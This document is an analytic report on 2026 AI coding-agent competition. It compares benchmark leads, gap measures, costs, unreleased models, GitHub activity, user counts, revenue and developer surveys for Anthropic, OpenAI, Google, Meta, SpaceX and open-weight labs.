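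The May index scores, 66 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, come from Tech Jacks Solutions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol led both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on SlopCode Bench, which tests how agents cope when a program's requirements keep changing. Anthropic's August and November leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are smaller than in the first table because, in Snorkel AI's results, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had narrowed them by late August and November, respectively.

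Five of these 14 leads are under 2 points, so they are best treated as ties. In September, even the two tests that Artificial Analysis ran itself had different leaders. Fable 5.1 led on the older Terminal-Bench, and Astra led on the newer one.

Older tests can understate the gaps between the leading models, which all score near the top. The Terminal-Bench team found Fable 5 4.9 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1, but 12.7 points ahead on version 3.0. This probably explains why Opus 5 looked level with GPT-5.6 Sol in July but far ahead on harder tasks.

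It doesn't explain the early July row as well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were practically tied on version 3.0, at 34.4% and 33.8%, but Fable 5 led by 7.2 points on the trimmed and revised version 4.0. If two agents get different results on 30% of the 66 tasks, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 13 points. Fable 5's lead over Sol is well within that margin, while Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 lead Sol by more than the margin.

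### Does the lead change hands with each release?

In a few cases, a lab's new flagship has led only until the other lab's next release. Fable 5.1 led for two days before Astra drew level. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work done in a terminal, Astra held the record at 68.1%. Anthropic's November models passed it with 74.6%, and then Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 77.1%.

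The pattern is weaker on general terminal work. Between April and early September, the lab that was behind on Terminal-Bench released five new flagships: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5 and Astra drew level. The other three fell short, and none of the five moved clearly ahead. (This uses version 2.1 for the first three and version 4.0 for the last two. On version 2.1, Sol did take the lead.)

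A new release from the trailing lab often fails to catch it up with the leader. A buyer who switched products at every launch would have moved to Claude Code for Opus 4.7 in April and back to Codex for GPT-5.5 a week later, and would not have had the best agent for terminal work during that week.

### Has Anthropic been the steady leader?

Anthropic has the better claim to having led steadily since June. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, its best model led or tied OpenAI's after every release from Fable 5 to GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. Late in November, Opus 5.5 also led Snorkel AI's tables for Senior SWE-bench, which tests senior-level programming tasks (39.3% to Astra's 36.8%), and LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design code libraries that other agents can use (48.9% to 45.1%).

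Fable 5.2 extended the run slightly, according to Anthropic's own figures. It scored 67.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 66.4% for Opus 5.5, and 60% on CursorBench 4.0, up from 58%, as relayed by thezvi. But the two models tie in the public table for Terminal-Bench 4.1.

Anthropic's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, looks narrow. On FrontierCode 2.0, Tabletowo lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 45.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 44.2%, a gap of about two tasks out of 132. Tabletowo's headline that OpenAI has regained the lead is fair for several of the professional and scientific tests it lists, but not for this coding test.

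There was also no steady leader in the months before June. Anthropic's public models trailed on Terminal-Bench through three releases, but Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro by 69.2% to 58.6%. That score deserves some caution because agents could look up real fixes in the original version of the benchmark.

### Do the two labs lead on different things?

The most lasting difference between the labs' flagships is cost. In July, the Terminal-Bench team found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 40% less than Fable 5 on version 3.0 for nearly the same pass rate. Sol used about half as many tokens but took more actions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar saving with Astra over Fable 5.1. The November figures for FrontierCode 2.0 show a much larger gap:

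| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.6% | $44.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 44.2% | $5.97 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8% | $1.29 |

At these prices, a customer could run GPT-6.2 Sol 34 times for the cost of one Fable 5.2 attempt, but OpenAI's comparisons may exaggerate the saving. On a different test, OpenAI compared Astra at "xhigh" effort with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Few customers would run Fable at maximum effort for everyday work, since Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks.

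Opus 5.5 can also be cheaper. When Vals AI ran both models in Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% at $0.50 per task and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.27% at $1.34. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where each model ran in its maker's harness at maximum effort, the full run cost $4,700 with Opus 5.5 and $3,300 with Astra. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra's score for about $600. The claim that OpenAI is cheaper is therefore best supported for hard tasks and for comparisons with Fable rather than Opus.

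OpenAI has often been faster too. In the Vals AI test, Astra took an average of 4 minutes 34 seconds per task, Opus 5.5 took 6:23 and Fable 5.1 took 8:20. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a less capable model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second. Anthropic has since worked on speed. It says Fable 5.2 generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and it sells a mode 2.5 times as fast for double the price.

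Benchmarks say less about which lab is better at long, loosely defined jobs, so the evidence here is mostly the opinion of experienced users. Several of them prefer Claude for this work:

- **Cursor's staff** thought Fable 5 did so well on ambiguous requests that they suspected it of cheating. They read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and concluded that the wins were real. Anthropic published this account to promote the model.
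- **thezvi** recommends Fable 5.2 for especially hard, complex or long tasks, and expects little improvement over Opus 5.5 on most others.

Jozefiak, however, a self-described Anthropic fan whose own agent runs on Claude models, resubscribed to OpenAI's Codex because GPT-6 Astra was much better at operating a computer, used fewer tokens for the same job and left more room within the plan's limits (*I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, 2026). Jozefiak cares most about how often a model needs correcting, and by that measure found Opus 5 disappointing and Opus 4.8 better for some work, even though Opus 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

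The same post lists three models from the past year that felt like a big step forward: Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.6 is on the list even though it trailed GPT-5.3-Codex by 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In February, thezvi judged the two products competitive in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and advised serious users to try both. A user can apparently get more out of the lower-scoring model, but one person's list isn't enough to tell how common this is.

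There is less evidence that each lab has a lasting lead in one type of task. OpenAI led on terminal work in the spring, but Anthropic led on the harder terminal tasks by late summer. In Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra has a small lead in web development, 1,797 to 1,762 on a rating scale. The evidence that OpenAI's agents are better at finding and fixing bugs is mainly Codex's high merge rate for bug fixes in 2025 and one user's praise for GPT-6.2 Astra as a code reviewer. A team that picks a lab for its strength at one kind of task should retest that strength after each major release.

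### What would count as a persistent lead?

A lead can reasonably be called lasting if a lab stays ahead through two new flagship releases from its rival, by more than the margin of error on at least two independently run coding tests. This excludes leads that appear on only one benchmark or exist only because the rival hasn't released a model recently.

No lab has met this standard. OpenAI led from February to June, through several Anthropic releases, but its lead over Opus 4.8 was only 4.5 points, and Anthropic was ahead on other tests. Anthropic came closer to the standard in the summer, with a 24-point lead on APEX-SWE in June and leads of 16.6 and 16.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But OpenAI released only one flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, before Astra matched Anthropic.

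Anthropic's current lead could still qualify as a lasting one. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first new OpenAI flagship since Opus 5.5 took the lead in September, and it already scores close to Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic would need to stay clearly ahead of Astra on at least two other tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.1 and APEX-SWE, and then do the same against OpenAI's next flagship.

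## Is the gap between the leaders and the rest widening or narrowing?

Google caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tests in October 2026, scoring within a few points above or below them. SpaceX's Grok models have probably narrowed their gap but are still well behind. Meta was far behind on hard tasks in September and may have gained since, though the evidence is limited. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost ground on hard terminal tasks between mid-August and late September, and also lost their price advantage on those tasks. Some of these answers depend on how one measures the gap.

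### Four ways to measure a gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the leader's pass rate minus the rival's, in percentage points. This is how many more tasks out of 100 the leader completes.

The odds ratio compares two agents' odds of success, where odds are successes divided by failures. An agent that passes 80% of tasks has odds of 80/20, or 4, and one that passes 60% has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, while two equal agents have a ratio of 1. The odds ratio reveals differences near the top of the scale that look trivial in percentage points. Going from 90% to 95% is a gain of only 5 points, but it halves the number of failures.

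*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures a new open model's lag from the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026 by this measure, because it matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Because the lag is the age of the closed model that the open model has matched, it can be short even when the newest model is far ahead.

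Cost at equal quality compares the prices of the cheapest models on each side that reach a given score. It matters most to customers who already find the weaker models good enough.

Different measures of the gap can disagree, as an invented example shows. In January the leader passes 60% of a test and its rival passes 50%. By July they pass 95% and 90%. The gap has halved from 10 percentage points to 5, but the ratio of the leader's odds of passing a task to the rival's has risen from 1.5 to 2.1. If the leader first reached 50% the previous October and 90% in March, the rival's lag has grown from three months to four. And if the rival charges a fifth of the leader's price for a 90% score, a customer who needs no more than that will think the rival is ahead.

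### The same two agents on an easier and a harder test

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which top agents score so high that the differences between them shrink or vanish. The Terminal-Bench team published a clear example when it released version 3.0 in July. It compared Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, on the old and new versions:

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
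|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Gap in points | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Odds ratio | 1.4 | 1.9 |

On version 2.1, Fable 5's odds are 5.2 (83.8/16.2) and Opus 4.8's are 3.7 (78.9/21.1). Only the test changed between the two columns, not the agents.

Tasks that every agent passes shrink the gap between total scores, because they count toward the total but don't separate the agents. Suppose every agent passes 70 of a test's 100 tasks, and two agents pass 70% and 50% of the other 30. Their total scores are 91% and 85%, so a 20-point gap on the harder tasks becomes a 6-point gap overall. Tasks that no agent can pass also shrink the gap, so points are a poor measure on a test where everyone scores below 10% too.

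The odds ratio corrects for only some of this. In the example it is 2.3 on the 30 harder tasks and 1.8 on the full set. The rise from 1.4 to 1.9 for the Claude models may mean that Fable 5's advantage is larger on harder work, but it could easily be chance, since the two versions have only 89 and 74 tasks.

A harder test widens the gap between some agents but not others. OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra stayed within half a point of Opus 4.8 on both versions of the test. Grok 4.5, run in Cursor's command-line tool, went from 0.4 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 to 3.3 points behind on version 3.0, and Fable 5's odds ratio over Grok 4.5 rose from 1.4 to 2.4.

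Google's small model Gemini 3.8 Flash is the most extreme case. On October 1, Vals AI listed it at 81.3% on version 2.1, 6.4 points behind the leader, Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI lists the same two models at 19.1% and 64.8%, a gap of 45.7 points. The harnesses differ, but a harness rarely makes that much difference.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash have converged on easier tests, but not on hard ones. Astra completes three times as many tasks as Gemini 3.8 Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This weakens the common view that the models are converging. AI Central (2026) defended that view in September, using these two models as its main example. It argued that labs now aim at the same benchmarks and that each release will narrow the remaining gaps.

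### The rivals on one hard test

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the best single test for tracking the other companies' progress, because it covers most of them and the top scores are still well below the maximum. The table compares each rival with the best Anthropic or OpenAI model released by the same date. The scores come from Snorkel AI's table, except for the last row, which uses Artificial Analysis' results as reported by Google DeepMind.

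| Rival model | Date (2026) | Score | Best Anthropic or OpenAI score | Gap in points | Odds ratio | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 16 | 12.4% | 44.5% (Fable 5) | 32.1 | 5.7 | At least 1.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | Aug 12 | 20.3% | 53.9% (Opus 5) | 33.6 | 4.6 | At least 2.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | Sept 21 | 37.6% | 58.2% (GPT-6 Astra) | 20.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Aug 14 | 41.8% | 53.9% (Opus 5) | 12.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
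| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Sept 22 | 41.8% | 64.8% (Opus 5.5) | 23.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Sept 2 | 14.5% | 57.9% (Fable 5.1) | 43.4 | 8.1 | At least 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Sept 2 | 19.1% | 57.9% (Fable 5.1) | 38.8 | 5.8 | At least 3.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Late Oct | 65.2% | 59.6% (Opus 5.5) | 5.6 ahead | 1.3 ahead | 0 |

Some lags are minimums because the oldest Anthropic or OpenAI model in the table, Opus 4.8 from May, already beats the rival model, and an older one might too.

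### Grok

SpaceX released three Grok models in just over two months, and the odds ratio fell with each one. The gap in points didn't fall until September, because Anthropic released Opus 5 between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The months column shows no sign that SpaceX is catching up. In late September, Grok 4.7 reached about the level that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached in June.

The choice of dates makes Grok look a little better. Opus 5.5 came out the day after Grok 4.7 and widened the gap back to 27.2 points and the odds ratio to 3.1. The July score may also be too low. Grok 4.5 scored 12.4% on version 4.0 in SpaceX's own harness, Grok Build, but had scored 17.8% on version 3.0 in Cursor's tool, even though the leading models all scored higher on version 4.0 than on 3.0. Grok 4.7 also ran at a higher effort setting than the two earlier models. Grok has clearly improved a lot, but it is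 less certain that it has gained on the leaders.

The gap is smaller on ordinary work. In September, Grok 4.6 passed 83% of attempts on Kryukov and Petrov's Ruby on Rails tasks, compared with 92% for the two best models.

### Google

The two Google rows make Google's improvement look faster than it was, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is a small, cheap model and Gemini 4 Carbon is a flagship. The standing of Google's larger models fell and then recovered over the year.

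In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by four points and ranked first in its agent-based coding category, at less than half the cost of its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By early summer, newer models had overtaken it. On the Terminal-Bench team's version 2.1 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's harness scored 12.7 points lower than GPT-5.5 in Codex.

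The gap again looked larger in relative terms on hard tasks. Lu and colleagues reported that Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7% on the 50 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode. That 8.7-point gap is close to the 8.2-point gap between the same models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on FrontierCode Opus 4.8 scored almost three times as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 4 Carbon closed most of this gap in October. An October 28 notice from Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks it second to Opus 5.5 on the Coding Agent Index. Google DeepMind's own comparison table shows it practically tied with GPT-6 Astra on SWE-sweep (9.6% to 9.5%) but behind Astra on FrontierSWE 2 (61.2% to 65.5%). In November, Anthropic reported 69.9% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE 2, which widened Google's deficit on that test from 4.3 points to 8.7.

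Carbon's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also depends on the harness. Artificial Analysis runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, where Opus 5.5 scores 59.6%. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 scores 64.8%, almost the same as Carbon's 65.2%, so the models seem about level. We can infer little from this about Antigravity, the product in which most developers would use a Gemini model, because none of these tests ran it.

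### Meta

Meta's trend is hard to measure because its scores come from different tests. The September rescoring of the Coding Agent Index widened the gap between Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code and the leader from 3 points to 8 (54 against 62), although Meta's product hadn't changed. Meta's score of 14.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggests that the larger gap was more accurate, at least for difficult terminal work.

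Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October, looks much closer to the leaders. On Agentic Coding 2.0, a separate set of terminal tasks run by Snorkel AI, it scored 43.6%, between GPT-6 Astra at 47.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 42.8%. The odds ratio between Astra and Muse Wonder is only 1.2. This may show real progress, but Meta's older model isn't among the leading scores on that test, so there is no earlier score to compare with. A Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for Muse Wonder would show whether the progress is real.

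Meta had seemed fairly close to the leaders in general ability even in the spring. Its original Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had both passed that level on February 5, two months earlier. Good general scores evidently didn't carry over to hard coding tasks.

### Open-weight models

GLM-5.3 was 12 points behind the leader on its release in August and 23 points behind five weeks later. Its lag grew from 2.2 to 3.4 months, although the model had not changed. The lag of open models grows by a day each day until a better one is released, and then drops. A measurement on a single date can therefore overstate or understate the gap, so averages over several months are more useful.

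Epoch AI's latest estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The gap seems to have widened slightly, but the change may not be real, because Tech Jacks Solutions gives a 90% range of 7 to 11 points for the newer figure.

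The newer estimates of the lag cover narrower skills and are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 16, and open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of furniture assembly in September. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). According to FutureSearch, US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

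Open models seem to do best in coding. Doubleword's *Prediction* measured their lag on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the average had stayed just under five months. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately. GLM-5.3's lag of 2.2 months in August is in line with the coding result.

These coding lags may well be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose data outsiders can't see. The makers of open models may tune them more closely to well-known public tests, or some of the answers may be in the models' training data. Terminal-Bench is public, so GLM-5.3's lag on private coding work could be several months longer than the lag in the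 table.

Open models score nearly as well as the leaders on everyday coding tasks. GLM-5.3 passed 50 of 63 attempts on the Rails tasks in August, eight more than GLM-5.2, according to Ruby on Rails (2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better, finishing one attempt behind the leader in both August and September. The leaders fail only five of 63 attempts, so this test could hardly show a large lead even if one existed.

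On the benchmarks Moonshot published when it announced Kimi K3 in July, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old at the time. Because Moonshot chose the tests, Kimi K3 probably lagged the US frontier by more than seven weeks.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since taken first place on a hard test, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. In late November it scored 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. A year earlier, few people would have expected a Chinese model to lead any hard coding test run by an independent American company. But the margin over Astra is about two tasks out of 66, and K3.1 Pro fixed only about half as many of VentureBeat's planted bugs as the Claude models did.

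If K3.1 Pro's weights are public, as Kimi K3's are, then the open-weight gap on this test has closed, and Epoch's figure of four months is out of date for terminal work. If they aren't, the result shows a Chinese lab catching up, but companies can't run the model on their own computers.

### Cost at equal quality

Open-weight models have a reputation for being cheap, and in August GLM-5.3 was cheap even on hard tasks. Running Terminal-Bench 4.0 with it cost $2,700. The cheapest Anthropic or OpenAI model that scored at least as high was Opus 5, which cost $6,100 but solved more tasks.

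That advantage lasted until September 22, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, which scored 49.4% for $1,500. A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.2% for $600. Every priced model from other companies in Snorkel AI's table then cost more than GPT-6.1 Sol and scored lower. (Snorkel gives no cost for Meta's model.) Grok 4.7 cost six times as much and scored 37.6%. On these tasks, open-weight models went from being cheaper at equal quality to being more expensive.

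The price of top performance fell just as fast. Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% for $6,200 at the start of September, and within four weeks that level of performance cost about 90% less. Astra's saving over Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index was much smaller, at about 40%.

For easier work, cheap models from other companies can still be a good deal. In May, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored a few points below the leading agents but cost $0.07 per task, while they cost more than $4. The tests used then were easier than the current ones, so it is unknown whether Composer would compare as well on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Cursor's newer work with SpaceX uses Grok models, which cost more than Composer and are further behind the leaders on that test.

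Gemini 3.7 Flash is also cheaper but less reliable than Fable 5.1. It passed 45 of the 63 Rails attempts for $17.85 in total, or $0.40 per pass, while Fable cost $1.29 per pass. But Gemini failed 18 attempts and Fable failed five, and paying someone to find and fix the 13 extra failures will quickly use up the $57 saved.

On Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, in which coding had a weight of only 20% in September, the price advantage of open models has varied without a clear trend:

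- In April, three Chinese open models offered ability comparable to leading closed models at between half and one-sixth of the price.
- In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, hardly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that K3 is nearly three times the size of the previous Kimi model, and Moonshot raised its output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens.
- In September, GLM-5.3-Flash matched GPT-5.6 Terra at 18% of the cost, $0.25 against $1.40, according to Artificial Analysis.

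The best open models are getting larger and more expensive to run, while smaller, mid-quality ones remain cheap, so buyers need to compare prices at a specific quality level. The comparisons also use prices per token, but Artificial Analysis points out that many people use coding agents through subscriptions, and a company with its own hardware can run an open-weight model without paying its maker.

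### Models that labs haven't released

These gaps compare models with public scores, and a lab may be using a stronger model internally. Anthropic's restricted model from April, Claude Mythos Preview, gives some idea of the difference. Digital Applied lists it at 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 87.6% for Opus 4.7, the best Claude model on general sale that month, a gap of 6.3 points (odds ratio 2.2). Contamination makes scores on that benchmark unreliable, but Mythos Preview also did much better on other coding tests. Anthropic's ordinary customers got a model with a similar score in June, Fable 5, at 95.0%.

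Anthropic was therefore about two months ahead of its own public products. Adding that to Epoch's estimate would put open-weight models roughly six months, instead of four, behind the best closed model in existence in May. Epoch also infers that unreleased models make the measured lag too small, but doesn't estimate by how much. Tech Jacks Solutions suggests that the true lag may be six, eight or more months. This is a guess, but the Mythos case supports the lower end.

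The correction applies to the followers too. Google, Meta and the Chinese labs also have models in development, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November but held back its weights for safety testing. If every lab waits two months before releasing a model, the gaps between labs are about as large as they look from outside. They are larger only if the leaders wait longer, which is plausible for models with dangerous hacking abilities, because labs have the most reason to restrict those.

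Public scores can also overstate the gap. In mid-June, Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' test of professional tasks but was not available for use (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For a developer choosing a tool that week, the leaders' advantage was therefore smaller than the table showed.

Unreleased models can reverse the apparent trend only if the delay before release changes. If the leading labs start holding back their best models for longer, public scores will show the rest catching up while the real gap stays the same or grows. One two-month delay isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. Labs would have to publish the dates when their staff first used each model and when they started selling it.

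## Do users and revenue follow quality?

Users and revenue follow quality only loosely. A new model often brings a coding agent more users within weeks, and a lab whose models stay well behind for months seems to lose customers. But small leads on coding tests have had little visible effect on market share. Claude Code's estimated revenue grew fastest in spring 2026, while OpenAI led on terminal tasks. That revenue leveled off in July, a month after Anthropic took its largest lead of the year. Price, usage limits and bundling probably matter as much as a few points on a benchmark.

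### Public GitHub activity

Some coding agents leave a mark on their work, such as a line crediting the agent in a commit (a saved set of changes). According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the December report on its Coding Agents Index, Claude Code accounts for 83% of the 225.8 million marked commits and pull requests on public GitHub. In a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests, 16.9% had Claude Code's mark, with a sampling error of less than 2 points. A separate count of one full day's pull requests gave 17.5%.

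One in six is therefore a good estimate of how often Claude Code's mark appears. The 83% figure doesn't reliably measure its market share, though, because Claude Code signs its work by default and most competitors don't. Codex doesn't sign commits, so Amplifying counts only the pull requests that Codex's cloud service opens. Work that Codex does on a developer's computer appears under the developer's name, as does most work in editors such as Cursor. If three developers each make ten commits and open one pull request, the one using Claude Code adds at least ten to the index, the one using Codex in the cloud adds one, and the one using Codex on a laptop adds none.

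Weekly pull requests are a fairer comparison. In the week of November 23, 1.9 million pull requests were marked as Claude Code's, 286,000 as Codex's, 107,000 as Cursor's and about 15,000 as Devin's. Claude Code's lead over Codex is still more than six to one, although this count also leaves out local Codex work. In September 2025 Codex was ahead, with 82,000 a week to Claude Code's 7,700.

The same table shows almost no activity for two other products. GitHub's Copilot agent has 170 pull requests for the week, down 99% in four weeks, and Google's Jules has nine, after 230,000 in the month of May. A measurement fault is a better guess than a real decline, because two products from different companies are unlikely to lose nearly all their users in the same month. Amplifying treats the Copilot decline as real because it counts that agent's bot account exactly, but it could still miss pull requests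 if GitHub renamed the account or changed how it labels the work. Codex also seemed to disappear briefly in November 2025, when the signal Amplifying used to detect it stopped working.

The report's text also contradicts its tables, apparently because the numbers update automatically and many of the sentences don't. The text describes Codex as flat at 135,000 to 155,000 pull requests a week, about half the number in the table, and Jules as a "quiet riser". Some of the totals are also out of date. The report lists 4.2 million pull requests opened by Claude Code and 5.1 million by Codex, the same totals that Amplifying's *Claude Code vs OpenAI Codex* gave in June. At its current rate, Claude Code would open 4.2 million in less than three weeks. The weekly figures for Claude Code are usable, but the all-time pull request totals and anything calculated from them are not.

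### Weekly users

Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 (虎嗅网, *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？*, 2026) and 1.6 million in early March (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). In April it grew from 3 million to 4 million in two weeks (Neowin, *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*), and on June 2 it had more than 5 million (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026).

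On July 9, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, folded the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. OpenAI's later user counts combine Codex and Work, unlike the earlier ones. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* gives 6 million users on July 12 and 8 million within days. 钛媒体's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* puts the figure at 20 million by late August and adds that nobody outside OpenAI can now tell how many of them are programmers. About 20% of Codex users already weren't developers in June, before the counts were combined.

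Weekly user counts are useful for spotting sudden changes in interest, but they are a poor measure of how much work a product does. They also count someone who asked for one small fix the same as someone who ran agents all week.

### Revenue

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes revenue for its coding agent. Anthropic said in February that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion. TickerTrends, a data-tracking company, extrapolated from that figure and estimated that it had reached $15.1 billion by August 10, 钛媒体 reports. Its $8.8 billion estimate for Codex has a much weaker basis, because it assumes that Codex brings in 45% of OpenAI's revenue from businesses, which is itself an estimate. TickerTrends also reported that Codex revenue grew 20.8% over four weeks, compared with 5.2% for Claude Code, but the Codex figure is really an estimate of growth in all of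 OpenAI's revenue from businesses.

Amplifying's site puts Cursor's revenue at about $4 billion a year, up from $3 billion in April. Its figure for Claude Code is still the $2.5 billion from February, so a reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that Cursor earns more.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures published a wider estimate in November, in *2026* (2026). It combined its own market analysis with a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers by the polling company Morning Consult, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo estimates that businesses are spending $34.0 billion a year on AI coding products. Of that, $24.0 billion goes to Claude Code and Codex together and $10.1 billion to independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. The $24.0 billion is very close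 to TickerTrends' total for the two products, though both estimates may draw on the same public disclosures.

Menlo owns part of Anthropic, as its report discloses. The stake matters little for the combined figure but more for Menlo's ranking of the labs. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on API access, where companies pay to use models from their own software, rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%. Around the start of 2026, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI first, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out. Each firm ranked a lab it had invested in first, though both rankings could be right because the firms measured different kinds of spending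 at different companies.

Revenue also understates how much cheap models are used. According to Menlo, open-weight models' share of the tokens used by US businesses rose from 11% to 19% between September 2025 and September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Their average price was $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models.

### Surveys and company payments

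The best recent survey is JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide. JetBrains makes code editors and sells its own AI tools, but it reports only 9% for those tools, so it hasn't obviously tilted the results.

| Product used at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | – | 21% (29% a year earlier) |
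| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| OpenCode | – | 7% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

The January figures come from a different survey, of about 10,000 developers (JetBrains, 2026), so small changes may not be real. The difference between surveys can't explain changes as large as Claude Code's doubling and Codex's fivefold rise. The newer survey closed in July, so it would have missed most of Codex's summer growth.

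Other surveys are older or narrower. Francis (2026), in *Claude Code vs Cursor vs GitHub Copilot vs Codex*, reports results from *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter read mostly by experienced engineers. In January and February, 46% of its roughly 900 respondents named Claude Code among their favorite tools, compared with 19% for Cursor and 9% for Copilot. Francis's employer belongs to Anthropic's partner network. The Stack Overflow survey that Francis cites has 49,000 respondents but dates from July 2025, before most of the growth of Claude Code and Codex.

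Ramp, which handles business expenses, has an index of which AI companies its customers pay. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in the index in April 2026, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The October shares were 44.8% and 40.6%, as Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) relays. The index counts companies, mostly in the US, that pay any amount, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes, so a company that buys one chatbot subscription counts the same as one that spends millions on coding agents.

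Anthropic leads on all four measures that cover both labs, but the size of its lead varies enormously:

| Measure (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
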